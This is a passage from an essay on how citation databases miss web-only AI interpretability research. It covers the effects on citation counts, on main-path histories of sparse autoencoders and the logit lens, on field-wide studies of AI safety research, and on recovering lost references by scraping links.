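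An Alignment Forum post about *A Mathematical Framework* is titled *Transformer Circuits*. By the simple similarity measure used earlier, that title and the article's full title score 40/69, or about 0.58, well below the 0.85 that some researchers require. The two should not match, because the post is a reader's commentary and should have its own record. But a reference that cited the article itself under the post's title would also go unmatched.

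Citations split between two records can still be recovered, unlike those lost to a missing record. If one record has 100 citations and the other has 54, someone who finds both can add them up after removing duplicates, since a paper that cites both versions appears in both counts. But most users take the first record they find, so they would see only 100 citations.

Splitting a paper's record can even raise its author's h-index, a common measure of a researcher's output. The h-index is the largest number h for which a researcher has h works with at least h citations each. An author with a single paper and ten citations has an h-index of 1. If a database splits that paper into two records with five citations each, her h-index rises to 2.

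### Unfair comparisons between authors, laboratories and years

If two works have the same four rates, their counts shrink by the same proportion and the more cited work still has the higher count. Comparisons become unreliable when the rates differ. In the invented example, even after the bakers' report gets a record, it would need about 1.8 times as many true citations as the nutritionist's paper to reach the same count.

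*A Mathematical Framework* and *Toy Models* share nine authors. Sixteen other people worked only on the first, including its second author, Neel Nanda, and seven worked only on the second, including its second author, Tristan Hume. In a database that has a record for *Toy Models* but not for *A Mathematical Framework*, Hume gets full credit for his article and Nanda gets none for his, regardless of either article's quality or influence.

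Missing records also distort comparisons between laboratories. Olah and colleagues gave OpenAI as their affiliation on *Zoom In*, which has a DOI. Those who moved to Anthropic then published on a site without DOIs. A database that depends on identifiers would count the group's earlier work under OpenAI and omit much of its later work. An evaluator who ranked the two companies by citations to their interpretability research could easily mistake the effect of changing websites for a difference in influence.

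Missing records also distort citation counts by year. Chris Olah is an author of *Zoom In* (2020), *A Mathematical Framework* (2021), *Toy Models* (2022) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). If a database has records for only the two with identifiers, *Zoom In* and *Toy Models*, a chart of the four works' citations by year of publication would show bars for 2020 and 2022 and gaps for 2021 and 2023. The group's 2021 and 2023 work would appear to have had no influence.

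The citation counts of two arXiv papers can also be hard to compare if the papers have different readers. A paper read mostly by people who write on forums and blogs would lose many citations, because many of the documents citing it would have no records. A paper read mostly by academic language researchers would lose few. This bias is harder to notice than a missing work because both papers would have good records themselves.

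Semantic Scholar also counts "Highly Influential" citations, a more selective measure on which web research is likely to do worse. According to Kinney and colleagues, a citation gets this label if the citing text mentions the work repeatedly on its own, uses phrases such as "build upon", or refers to the work's tables or figures. The two papers must also have no authors in common. The software needs the citing document's text to apply the label, so a forum post whose text it hasn't processed can't be the source of a highly influential citation, even if the database has the link.

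If the cited work has no record, no citation to it can receive the label. Adhikari takes the mathematical notation from *A Mathematical Framework*, uses its categories to analyse a two-layer model, and returns to the article in several sections. This citation would very probably qualify. Méloux and colleagues mention the same article once, in a survey of earlier work. Without a record, neither citation is counted, and the difference between them is lost too.

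### When a post later becomes a paper

When a post also appears as a paper soon afterward, with the same title and authors, a database can count nearly all of its citations. The arXiv version of *Toy Models*, for example, appeared only a week after the web version and kept its title and authors. Almost everyone who has cited the work could have chosen either version, and a database that matches by title can credit the preprint with references to both.

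A longer delay or a new title makes the repair less complete. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 documents cite a post before its authors publish it as a paper. Of the next 160 citations, 120 go to the paper and 40 to the post. If the database treats the two versions as one work and loses nothing else, the count is 200. If it has a record only for the paper and can't match references to the post, the count is 120. The missing 80 include every citation from before the paper came out, so the work seems to have had no readers until then.

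The title strongly affects whether the versions merge. Kinney and colleagues note that authors sometimes release an updated version under an "almost completely different" title. Semantic Scholar's merging program first groups records by title, so it would probably never compare such a pair. Authors and other users can get errors corrected only if someone notices them, and even then the paper can't be merged with a post that has no record.

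Sometimes other people write the later paper, and citations to it do not add to the original post's count. In 2023 Nanda described attribution patching, a fast way to estimate which parts of a network matter for an output, on his personal website. Later that year Syed, Rager and Conmy tested the method in a paper on arXiv. Méloux and colleagues cite that paper among the existing methods for finding circuits but do not cite Nanda's post. Their choice is reasonable, since the paper contains the test. Merging software should not combine the two counts, because the post and the paper are different works, and who first had the idea is a separate question from how many citations each has received.

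There is also a selection effect, because posts become papers only when their authors have the time and a reason to write them up. A company researcher who doesn't need academic credit has little reason to write what Distill's editors called a "proxy paper". Important work can therefore exist only on the web for years. *A Mathematical Framework* still has only a web version nearly five years after it came out. Elhage and colleagues promised a second paper extending its ideas to larger models, but citations of a sequel don't count towards the original.

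## How missing documents distort the history of ideas

A historian traces a method's lineage by following the chain of citations from each paper back to the older work it cites. A missing record does more damage here than in a citation count, because it removes one work from the chain and also disconnects the works on either side of it.

### Main path analysis

A lineage is easiest to see as a graph in which each work is a point and an arrow runs from each cited work to the work that cites it. The arrows therefore follow ideas forward in time. Since authors can normally cite only what already exists, the arrows shouldn't form loops.

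The graph of a whole field has far too many arrows to read. Main path analysis, which Norman Hummon and Patrick Doreian introduced in 1989, picks out the route that carries the most traffic. The analyst finds the starting works, which cite nothing else in the graph, and the end works, which nothing else in the graph cites. She then counts every route from a starting work to an end work. A link's weight is the number of routes that pass through it:

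weight of the link from u to v = (routes from any starting work to u) × (routes from v to any end work)

The factor for u is 1 if u is a starting work, and the factor for v is 1 if v is an end work. In a common version of the method, the main path is the route whose links have the largest total weight.

Here is an invented example with seven works on salt in bread. The bakers' association's contribution is a post on its website, marked P.

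| Work | Year | Contribution | Cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2015 | Paper showing that people get much of their salt from bread | None of the others |
| B | 2017 | Paper on a salt substitute | A |
| P | 2018 | Post proposing coarser salt, which tastes stronger, so bakers can use less | A |
| C | 2019 | First paper to test coarse salt | P |
| D | 2020 | Larger test | P, C |
| E | 2021 | Test in commercial bakeries | C, D |
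| F | 2022 | Review of ways to reduce salt | B, E |

Four routes lead from A to F: A–B–F, A–P–D–E–F, A–P–C–E–F and A–P–C–D–E–F. Two of them use the link from D to E. The formula also gives two, since two routes reach D and one leaves E. The next table gives the weight of every link, then repeats the count for a database that has no record of the post.

| Link | Weight with the post | Weight without it |
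|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 1 |
| A to P | 3 | No link |
| B to F | 1 | 1 |
| P to C | 2 | No link |
| P to D | 1 | No link |
| C to D | 1 | 1 |
| C to E | 1 | 1 |
| D to E | 2 | 1 |
| E to F | 3 | 2 |

Removing the post shortens the main path from A–P–C–D–E–F, with a total weight of 11, to C–D–E–F, with a total weight of 4.

No route now leads from A to C, so the work on coarse salt seems unconnected to the research that gave people a reason to reduce salt. A's only visible descendants are the substitute and the review. C also looks like the origin of the coarse salt idea, because nothing it cites remains in the graph. C cited the post correctly, but the database dropped the reference. As a result, the idea is wrongly dated to 2019 instead of 2018.

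A different error occurs if the database lists the post but not its references, as with a "[CITATION]" entry in Google Scholar. Only the link from A to P disappears. The post then becomes a starting work, and the main path runs P–C–D–E–F. The post gets too much credit, because the bakers seem to have thought of the problem themselves.

Even with complete data, main path analysis also wouldn't show why one work cites another. It counts routes, so a citation that criticises a work or mentions it in passing adds as many routes as one that acknowledges a real influence. Someone has to read the texts to find out what one work took from another.

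### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one, meaning the numbers the larger network computes internally as it processes an input. The autoencoder has to rebuild each list of activations, x, by adding up a few directions from a learned dictionary. Ideally each direction corresponds to one feature that a person can understand. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used, training minimises this quantity:

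‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, and c lists how much the autoencoder uses each direction. The first term penalises poor reconstructions. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in c, which pushes most of them to zero, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

The motivation came from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which showed in September 2022 how a network can store more features than it has neurons. The paper listed dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, among three possible ways to recover those features. That December, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture tried a very simple form of dictionary learning and posted the results on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*.

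They built artificial activations from directions they had chosen themselves, with twice as many directions as dimensions, and trained an autoencoder on them. For each true direction, they found the most similar direction in the learned dictionary, then averaged the similarities. To their surprise, the autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely when the penalty was suitable. The results on a small six-layer language model were too different from the artificial case to interpret. They warned that the post was "not intended to be a polished research product" and said they were sharing it early so that others could build on it.

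Other researchers followed up, and much of their work also appeared on the forums. In June 2023, *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* repeated the experiment on artificial data and released code for it. Conjecture had kept its own code proprietary. Further posts in June and July applied the method to small language models and then used another language model to score how understandable the features were. Cunningham and colleagues then posted a paper on arXiv in September. They trained autoencoders mainly on models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and found features that scored higher for interpretability than those from several older methods, though the advantage shrank in later layers.

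In the paper, Cunningham and colleagues write that they are building on the December post and that it "motivated this work". They also cite it as experimental evidence that the method can recover true features. Sharkey is an author of both, and the post's influence on the paper is clear. In a later comment under the post, Sharkey explains that he had scaled the sparsity penalty wrongly and that, as far as he remembers, Logan Smith found the mistake while working on the paper.

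The debt of Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, published in October 2023, to the forum work is harder to judge. The article describes that work as a parallel investigation prompted by Anthropic's own *Toy Models*, and says Sharkey and his co-authors "deserve credit" for concentrating on sparse autoencoders when Anthropic was exploring them as one option among several. But the two groups were in contact throughout. Trenton Bricken, the article's first author, commented on the December post before it was published, and according to *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* he had reproduced its results by June. The post's appendix cites a 2022 paper led by Bricken on how noise in training produces sparse features. An arrow from the post to the article is correct, but it doesn't show that the two groups were exchanging ideas in both directions.

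### What survives without the posts

Six works are enough to test how the missing records affect this history. Four have already been described. The fifth is a 2021 arXiv paper by Zeyu Yun and colleagues, who applied dictionary learning to a transformer before *Toy Models* appeared, and the sixth is *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). Of the six, only Conjecture's report and *Towards Monosemanticity* are web-only.

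| Citing work | Works in the group that it cites | Links left without Conjecture's report | Links left without either web-only work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture's report (2022) | *Toy Models* | None | None |
| Cunningham and colleagues (2023) | Yun, *Toy Models*, Conjecture's report | 2 | 2 |
| Bricken and colleagues (2023) | Yun, *Toy Models*, Conjecture's report, Cunningham | 3 | None |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) | *Toy Models*, Conjecture's report, Cunningham, *Towards Monosemanticity* | 3 | 2 |
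| Total | 12 links | 8 | 4 |

With all six works, the graph has 11 routes, and the main path has a total weight of 15. It runs from *Toy Models* to Conjecture's report, then to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, *Towards Monosemanticity* and the 2025 paper. Without the report, seven routes remain, and two tie for the largest total weight, 8. Both pass through the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, but one starts at *Toy Models* and the other at Yun's paper.

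The chain doesn't break here, unlike in the bread example, because Cunningham and colleagues cite *Toy Models* and Yun directly as well as the post. Authors who cite older sources along with the immediate one keep the lineage traceable when a record is missing. The other two errors do occur. In the graph, the attempt to take features out of superposition with a sparse autoencoder seems to begin with Cunningham and colleagues, nine months after it actually did. If *Towards Monosemanticity* is missing as well, the graph also lacks the article that, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, inspired "a flurry of followup work". Six works chosen by hand can't show which path dominates the whole literature, but the links in the table come from the texts, so a database without those records does lose real links.

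Whether the post counts as the origin of the idea depends on how the idea is defined. Bricken and colleagues cite earlier researchers who used a sparse autoencoder on word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent single words), work that Saphra and Wiegreffe date to 2018. Conjecture's report refers to work on sparse coding from as early as 1996. The report's contribution was to show that a very simple autoencoder could undo superposition in artificial data. Sharkey himself estimates that it moved this line of research forward by only 0.1 to 4 months. A missing record may therefore distort the credit for sparse autoencoders more than the account of how they came about.

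### Wrong dates on works that are in the database

A history can also go wrong when every work has a record, if a record has the wrong date. Cunningham and colleagues list the December 2022 post under 2023, probably because they accessed the page on 10 May 2023, the access date in their reference. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* lists it under 2022. A database that copied the date from Cunningham and colleagues' reference would put the post in the wrong year.

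The same reference leaves out the words "Interim research report" from the title. Ignoring the brackets, the short and full titles share 61 characters and have a combined length of 146, so they score 122/146, or about 0.84, on the simple similarity measure used earlier. That is just under the 0.85 threshold that some researchers use, so even a database with a record of the post could miss this reference, the most important citation the post received.

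Cunningham and colleagues' paper appeared on arXiv in September 2023 and at the ICLR conference in 2024. The conference's record, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), has the same title but lists Robert Huben first and gives one author's surname as Smith instead of Riggs. Software should be able to merge the two versions because their titles match, but the merged record still needs a single date. OpenAlex treats the published version as the main one, so the merged record could well show 2024.

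That year would put the paper after *Towards Monosemanticity*, which cites it. The citation would then appear to point to a later paper, and an analyst who deletes such citations as errors would lose a real link. She might also conclude that Cunningham and colleagues had followed Anthropic. People also make this mistake without software. A reader who reviewed the December post on LessWrong apparently called it a reproduction of Anthropic's results. Sharkey pointed out that the timing made this impossible, and the reader apologised for confusing the order of the papers.

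Later summaries don't always make the order clear. Saphra and Wiegreffe, when introducing sparse autoencoders, cite *Towards Monosemanticity* with the year 2023 and Cunningham's paper with 2024, and don't cite the December post. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) include a short history in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of mechanistic interpretability. They write there that sparse autoencoders had reached models with billions of parameters by mid-2024, and cite Cunningham's paper, again with 2024, and a larger Anthropic study from that year. The date fits the Anthropic study, but Cunningham's experiments were a year older and mainly used models well below a billion parameters. A student who relied on that sentence would place Cunningham's paper too late and miss that it helped start this development.

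### The logit lens

The logit lens has a simpler history, and a more fragile one. Its source is *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist's 2020 LessWrong post. GPT-2, the language model in the post, represents each position in a text as a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest version), which 48 layers modify in turn. After the last layer, the model multiplies this list by a matrix W to get a score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 word pieces it can output. Nostalgebraist applied the final step early:

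scores at layer ℓ = W × hℓ

where hℓ is the list of numbers after layer ℓ. Nothing in the training requires the result to make sense for a middle layer, but it often did. Very early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, such as a word of the right grammatical type, and later layers gradually approached the final answer. Given a text that broke off after "We train GPT-3, an aut", some intermediate layers would have continued with "autoreceptor" before the model settled on "autoregressive".

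Nostalgebraist wrote that he had not seen the observation made elsewhere, though others may have done similar work that he hadn't read. The post names few predecessors. It compares the results with the view behind Universal Transformers, an earlier design in which a network repeatedly refines its guess, but it doesn't present the method as an extension of that work. A citation graph that omits the post therefore loses few links to earlier work.

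Researchers later developed the tuned lens, which trains a separate adjustment for each layer, because the logit lens gives unreadable results in the early layers of some models. They cite the logit lens post as the basis for their work. The survey by Barez and colleagues has consecutive sections on the logit lens, the tuned lens and a newer "Jacobian lens". A database without the post would still contain the papers on the later methods, but it would lack their common source, and the tuned lens would look like the first method of its kind.

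Saphra and Wiegreffe cite three works for the logit lens and related methods: a 2020 post by nostalgebraist, a 2022 paper by Mor Geva and colleagues, and a 2024 paper by Yung-Sung Chuang and colleagues. If a database drops the reference to the post, the 2022 paper becomes the oldest work left, and Geva and her colleagues would seem to have started a line of work that had already been public for two years, although nobody had claimed that they did.

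A paper on sparse autoencoders followed the forum report within a year and shared one author with it. Readers can still find that paper through an incomplete database, and its text credits the report. Nostalgebraist's post had no companion paper, so credit for the original observation depends entirely on references to a web page.

The post is also hard to date, because nostalgebraist kept revising it. After two readers suggested another way to compare the layers, he added a section that he thought resolved some of his confusion. In May 2021 he added a link to new code that applied the method to models with up to 2.7 billion parameters and included a variant that made some of them much easier to interpret. A citation to "nostalgebraist, 2020" can therefore refer to something he added in 2021, and neither the reference nor a database record would show this.

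LessWrong keeps a list of later posts that link to nostalgebraist's post. The earliest is from September 2020, and new ones were still appearing in July 2026, some discussing methods that didn't exist when nostalgebraist wrote. A citation database that has no records of the linking posts or the original misses all of these links.

### A post that set an agenda

Forum posts can also influence which problems people work on. In December 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind published "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability" on the Alignment Forum. The team said it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now preferred problems that bear directly on making AI safe. It wanted to measure progress on proxy tasks, practical tests that stand in for the eventual goal.

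A similar division appears in the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, who describe six orientations in the field. They head the first section "Pragmatic Interpretability: Proxy-Task-Oriented Safety Interventions" and the next "Ambitious Interpretability: Towards Complete Mechanistic Understanding". The shared vocabulary suggests that within a year the post had helped shape how researchers describe their field. But researchers may have picked up the terms from talks, colleagues or other papers, and a section heading isn't a citation. Nobody appears to have counted how many 2026 papers cite the post.

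When papers do cite the forum post, its missing record has the same effect as in the bread example. One of the 2026 papers would be the first recorded work on pragmatic interpretability, and an argument made by one company's team would look like a conclusion that several academic groups reached independently.

Even a complete database would miss much of an agenda's influence. A researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder can cite its source, usually in the methods section. But a researcher who drops a project because of an essay has no paper in which to cite it, and one who chooses a different project may justify the choice on its merits without mentioning the essay.

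### Citations that nobody made

Some links are missing because the author never made the citation. A reader has to open the citing document to distinguish this from a database gap. Cunningham and colleagues' paper contains a full reference to the December post, so if a database shows no link, it has an error that can be corrected. Saphra and Wiegreffe introduce sparse autoencoders without citing that post, so there is no citation for a database to record. The omission is defensible in a passage that mentions the method briefly, and it doesn't reflect a refusal to cite forum posts, since they cite nostalgebraist's. But it has the same effect on the citation graph as a missing record.

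Activation patching is the clearest case. A researcher runs a model on two slightly different inputs, copies some of the internal activations from the first run into the second, and measures how the output changes. If it shifts towards the first run's output, the copied activations probably carry the information that matters. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, changed "Bob" to "Vanessa" in sentences about Alice giving a snack to Bob, and tested how few features they had to copy to change the model's prediction.

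Neel Nanda's popular 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability credited activation patching to ROME, a paper from the same year by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who used the technique to locate and edit facts in a language model. Saphra and Wiegreffe correct this in a footnote, noting that Jesse Vig and colleagues had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020, as had Atticus Geiger and colleagues. Vig's paper appeared in the proceedings of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Databases cover such papers well, so a missing record is very unlikely to explain the wrong credit.

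Better coverage could make the error look more authoritative. The guide is a web page, so a database that began to include web pages would add a record for it and a link to it from ROME. The database would add no link from Vig's paper or Geiger's, because the guide credits neither for the technique. ROME's citation count would rise, and a main path that ran through the guide would lead back to 2022.

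An analyst can still recover the correct history because other authors cited the earlier work. Cunningham and colleagues describe activation patching as a form of causal mediation analysis, an older statistical approach, and cite Vig's 2020 paper for it. With both links in the citation graph, the analyst would at least see an older candidate for the origin and have a reason to read the texts. She would have no such reason if everyone had copied the credit from the guide.

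## What studies of the whole field leave out

One missing post can spoil the history of a single method, but it hardly affects a study of a whole field, which draws on thousands of documents. The risk there comes from the study's inclusion rules. If researchers include only conference papers, they leave out every forum post and company article, however many papers they collect.

### Interpretability at two language conferences

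Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed measurement of interpretability's influence in *From Insights to Actions*. They wanted to test critics' complaint that such research rarely helps anyone build better language systems. They started with 9,248 papers published at ACL and EMNLP, two leading language-technology conferences, from 2018 to 2023. They classed 477 as "interpretability and analysis", a broad label for work that mainly aims to understand models or methods better. For each of the 9,248 papers, they used Semantic Scholar to collect the works it cites and the works that cite it, which gave them a graph of 185,384 papers and 786,376 citation links.

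This graph starts from ACL and EMNLP papers, so a web-only article can enter it only as a citing or cited work, and only if Semantic Scholar has a record for it. Even then, most of the article's links are missing, because every link in the graph has an ACL or EMNLP paper on at least one end. For example, a citation from one Transformer Circuits article to another would not appear.

Most papers in the graph came from other venues and had no conference track, so the team trained a classifier to assign one from the title and abstract. They left out the 4.9% of papers without an abstract, a rule that would also remove a web page whose record holds only a title. By these labels, most citations of interpretability papers came from outside the interpretability track. The team then checked this using only ACL and EMNLP papers, whose tracks they knew. Of 2,283 citations of interpretability papers,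 846 (37.1%) came from other interpretability papers. Interpretability work made up an especially large share of references in the large language model track, at 11.2%, compared with 1.3% in the sentiment analysis track.

The check matters because the classifier found only 42% of the interpretability papers in a hand-labelled sample, although it never applied the label wrongly. Mosbach and colleagues argue that this makes their results conservative. But it inflates this result, because an interpretability paper that the classifier misses is counted as a paper from outside the field. The 37.1% figure doesn't have that problem.

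Interpretability also did well on two other measures. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from the same year. Interpretability papers ranked second among the tracks on betweenness centrality, which measures how often a paper lies on the shortest path between two others in the graph.

The team also surveyed 138 people in the field, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. All but five considered it important, and 60% of those who worked on other topics said it gave them research ideas. Most respondents thought progress would have been slower without it but not impossible.

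### Which of these findings could change

The ACL and EMNLP papers that Mosbach and colleagues studied would most likely still have more citations from outside interpretability than from inside if interpretability posts were counted. The known-track data have 1,437 citations from outside and 846 from inside, so the posts would have to add 591, or slightly more than one per paper for the 477 papers, to make the two equal. Saphra and Wiegreffe's history describes forum authors who largely ignored the language researchers' work, so their posts probably contain few such citations.

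The 37% share of citations that come from interpretability researchers may not hold for interpretability as a whole. If web articles also count as cited works, the share depends on who cites them. In an invented example where web articles have 2,000 citations and 80% come from interpretability researchers, the share would rise to 57%. Nobody appears to have measured the real share.

Missing records could also distort one of the study's less flattering findings about interpretability. Of the 50 most cited papers on other topics, 28 cited no interpretability paper in a way that Semantic Scholar classes as "highly influential". Mosbach and colleagues conclude that interpretability probably doesn't drive the most influential work. A paper that relied heavily on a web article with no record would be wrongly counted among the 28. However, better coverage would probably change this number very little.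 The examples named in the study (HotpotQA, BART and prefix-tuning) date from 2018 to 2021, before the Transformer Circuits Thread opened, so only older web work, such as Distill's, could have influenced them.

Records missing from citation databases can't change the survey answers, because respondents could consider anything they had read. But the sample is a problem, because the team advertised on language-technology mailing lists, social media and their own networks, and so reached different people than a survey on LessWrong would have. Doctoral students made up 41% of respondents.

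In their limitations section, Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge "a vast amount" of mechanistic work on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and company blogs, and say they may have missed influential pieces. They note that survey respondents mentioned some of these pieces. This did help, since the paper discusses the "residual stream", a metaphor it credits to Elhage and colleagues' web-only article. They also say that 477 papers are enough to represent broader trends in interpretability's impact on language research, but this is a weaker reassurance because all 477 come from the same two conferences.

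### Measurements of AI safety research

Other studies measure AI safety research, which usually includes interpretability. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) surveys mainly peer-reviewed work to challenge the idea that the field is chiefly about threats to human survival. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, publishes much larger counts, including those in *Still a drop in the bucket*. In 2026 another team used a language model to identify safety papers from the titles and abstracts of all papers accepted at three machine-learning conferences.

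*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) is a study of who writes papers with whom. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) is a scoping review, a survey that maps the research on a topic without grading the quality of each study.

| Study | Source of documents | Size | Main finding | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
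| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Web of Science and Scopus, plus works found through references | 383 papers | Safety research addresses many problems of current systems | Forums, most preprints, anything after 1 November 2023 |
| ETO | A merged collection of scholarly databases | About 45,000 articles, 2018–2023 | Safety makes up about 2% of AI research | Articles only in Chinese, pages without a record |
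| 2026 conference count | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019–2026 | 2,328 safety papers out of 55,794 | Safety's share rose from 0.3% to 8.3% | Workshop papers, preprints, reports, posts |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | 6,442 papers | 83.1% of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics | Preprints, journals, company reports |
| Sawant and Krejčí | arXiv and Google Scholar | No count in the methods section | Most detailed circuit analyses concern small models or narrow tasks | Editorials, non-technical position papers |

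Search terms, as well as the choice of venue, shape these results. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for AI terms together with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The largest group of papers they kept deals with noisy data and outliers. In machine learning, "robust" often means able to handle both, so the search terms probably explain part of this result. An interpretability paper with none of these words in its title, abstract or keywords could be included only if it was among the 117 additional works they found by following references.

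They list preprints, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as gaps in their coverage. Adding posts wouldn't undermine their point that a large body of practical safety research exists. But they can't say what share of the whole field is practical, because they excluded the forums where many people worried about human survival publish.

A study's definition of the field can exclude a post even when the database includes it. ETO counts research on making AI systems work as intended with few harmful side effects, including work on explainability and robustness. It does not normally count research agendas, and it is less likely to count articles that mainly reframe a problem. ETO might therefore leave Google DeepMind's post arguing for "pragmatic" interpretability out of its figures, even if the database had a perfect record of it.

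Sawant and Krejčí have the most permissive inclusion rule, which admits technical reports with tools or empirical results. They cite at least five Transformer Circuits articles and one from Anthropic's alignment blog. But none of their first 42 references is a LessWrong or Alignment Forum post, and their opening sections mention the logit lens twice without citing a source. They searched mainly arXiv and Google Scholar, and their rule can admit only the reports that their search finds.

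### How much research is missing

All these designs except the scoping review exclude most web-only work, so they certainly undercount. The size of the undercount depends on how broadly a study defines the field. ETO's figures imply about 2.25 million AI articles. Adding ten thousand safety posts to ETO's count, about five times what the Alignment Forum held in 2021, would raise safety's share only from 2% to about 2.4%.

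ETO warns that military and commercial research may never become public, and says its collection covers the large majority of published research in English. Forum posts don't fit well into either category, because they are public but few scholarly databases record them. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the collection draws on The Lens, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and arXiv, so it lacks whatever those sources lack.

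Leaving out posts affects the counts for narrow topics much more than for broad ones. The conference count includes 657 papers on interpretability, its largest safety topic, but only nine on AI control, which studies how to limit the damage a model could do if it worked against its developers. Adding nine substantial posts on AI control would double that topic's total.

Growth rates can also mislead because researchers who stop posting on forums and start submitting to conferences add to the count of papers without doing any more research. In the conference count, safety's share of accepted papers rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024, around the time mechanistic researchers were making that move. The move can't account for the whole rise, since most of the new papers had no connection to the safety organisations and funders that the team tracked. Nobody knows how much it does account for,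 because nobody has counted posts and papers together by the same rules.

### Who appears to lead

Rankings of organisations can change depending on how papers are credited, even when no document is missing. If each paper in the conference count is credited only to the organisation that led it, the top three are the research fellowship programme MATS (48 papers), the Quebec institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). If each paper is credited to every organisation with an author on it, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51.

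Anthropic's place on the second list also depends on where it publishes. The Transformer Circuits Thread's news feed lists 38 items from 2024 to July 2026, including 17 monthly updates. Adding the other 21 would bring Anthropic to 72, just behind OpenAI, and adding all 38 would bring it to 89. These totals don't make a fair new ranking, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish on the web, some Thread items may have become conference papers, and a short note isn't equal to a paper. But counting one website could be enough to reorder the list.

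ETO's earlier figures ranked Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford highest by number of safety articles, and Carnegie Mellon first by number of highly cited ones. Some articles weren't counted for any organisation because information about the authors' employers was missing. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports better employer data and a new date range of 2019 to 2024. But a company still gets no credit for an article that has no record in the database. It is reasonable to infer that including web-only work would change the leaders, but no one seems to have rerun a ranking with it.

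### Whether the field builds on itself

Counting citations in only some venues can also make researchers in a field appear to ignore each other's work. Mosbach and colleagues' figure of 37.1% covers only citations between ACL and EMNLP papers. It leaves out the BlackboxNLP workshop, the machine-learning conferences and the web, where interpretability researchers are especially likely to cite each other. A careless reader could conclude from the figure that these researchers ignore each other's work, though that conclusion appears in none of these studies.

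Roytburg and Miller find a divide between AI safety and AI ethics. Their percentages imply that out of every 100 collaborations, about 47 are between two safety researchers, 36 are between two ethics researchers, and 17 are across the divide. Missing posts are unlikely to overturn this finding, because forum posts by safety researchers would mostly add collaborations within the safety group. Bringing the in-group share down to half would take another 66 collaborations across the divide for every 100 already counted, with none added within either group. But joint authorship doesn't measure influence through reading, as Roytburg and Miller note, so the two groups could use each other's ideas without writing papers together.

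They had a good reason not to add preprints. To find the relevant ones, they would have had to follow links from papers they already had, so every preprint they added would already be connected to the network whose connections they wanted to measure. Mosbach and colleagues' graph has this problem. It leaves out any web article that neither cites an ACL or EMNLP paper nor is cited by one, even if Semantic Scholar has a perfect record of the article, so the graph can't show how much interpretability work is isolated from the language conferences.

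The opposite worry is that the field really does fail to build on its earlier work because so much of it is on the web. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) wrote in *AI safety*, an early count based on Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar, that publishing ideas in blogs and their comments makes "reinventing more likely", but they did not measure this. Saphra and Wiegreffe record complaints about newcomers rediscovering known results, which are better evidence that it happened but don't show how often.

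## Recovering citations by scraping links and reference lists

A reference that a database drops is still in the paper. In link scraping, software extracts such references and web addresses from papers and web pages and uses them to fill in the missing citations.

Nobody appears to have published a complete scrape of this kind for interpretability. The procedure described here takes steps from other extraction projects and adds rules for problems specific to web research. Cunningham and colleagues' 2023 paper provides a useful test case, because it cites Conjecture's December 2022 report with an incomplete title and the wrong year.

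### Extracting references from papers

The first step is to collect the citing papers, most of which are on arXiv. If the authors uploaded LaTeX source files, the scraper should read those instead of the PDF, which is harder to parse. If the source includes both ".bbl" and ".bib" files, the ".bbl" file is the better choice because it normally lists only the cited works, while the ".bib" file is the authors' own collection of references and may include works the paper never cites. For papers without source files, a program such as Grobid can read the PDF, with some errors.

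The scraper should save each reference's original wording, title, authors, year and web address. It should also search the main text and footnotes for web addresses, because some authors link to a post without adding it to the bibliography.

The reference to Conjecture's report gives the scraper the author names, the title "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders", the year 2023, a forum address and an access date of 10 May 2023.

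### Reducing addresses to one form

One page can have many addresses. Some differ only in details such as "http" instead of "https", a slash at the end or a tracking code after a question mark, which the scraper can remove with fixed rules. An arXiv paper's abstract page, PDF and revised versions also have different addresses, but they all contain the same arXiv number, so the scraper can store that number. Other duplicates have to be listed by hand. *A Mathematical Framework*, for example, has a second address on the Transformer Circuits site, and software can't reliably match the two.

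Copies of forum posts are easier to match because each post has an ID in its address. *GraphQL tutorial for LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum*, a 2018 guide to requesting forum data, has the same ID in its address on LessWrong and on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong posts. *nab 0.11.0*, a package that fetches web pages, recognises GreaterWrong addresses and retrieves the post from LessWrong instead.

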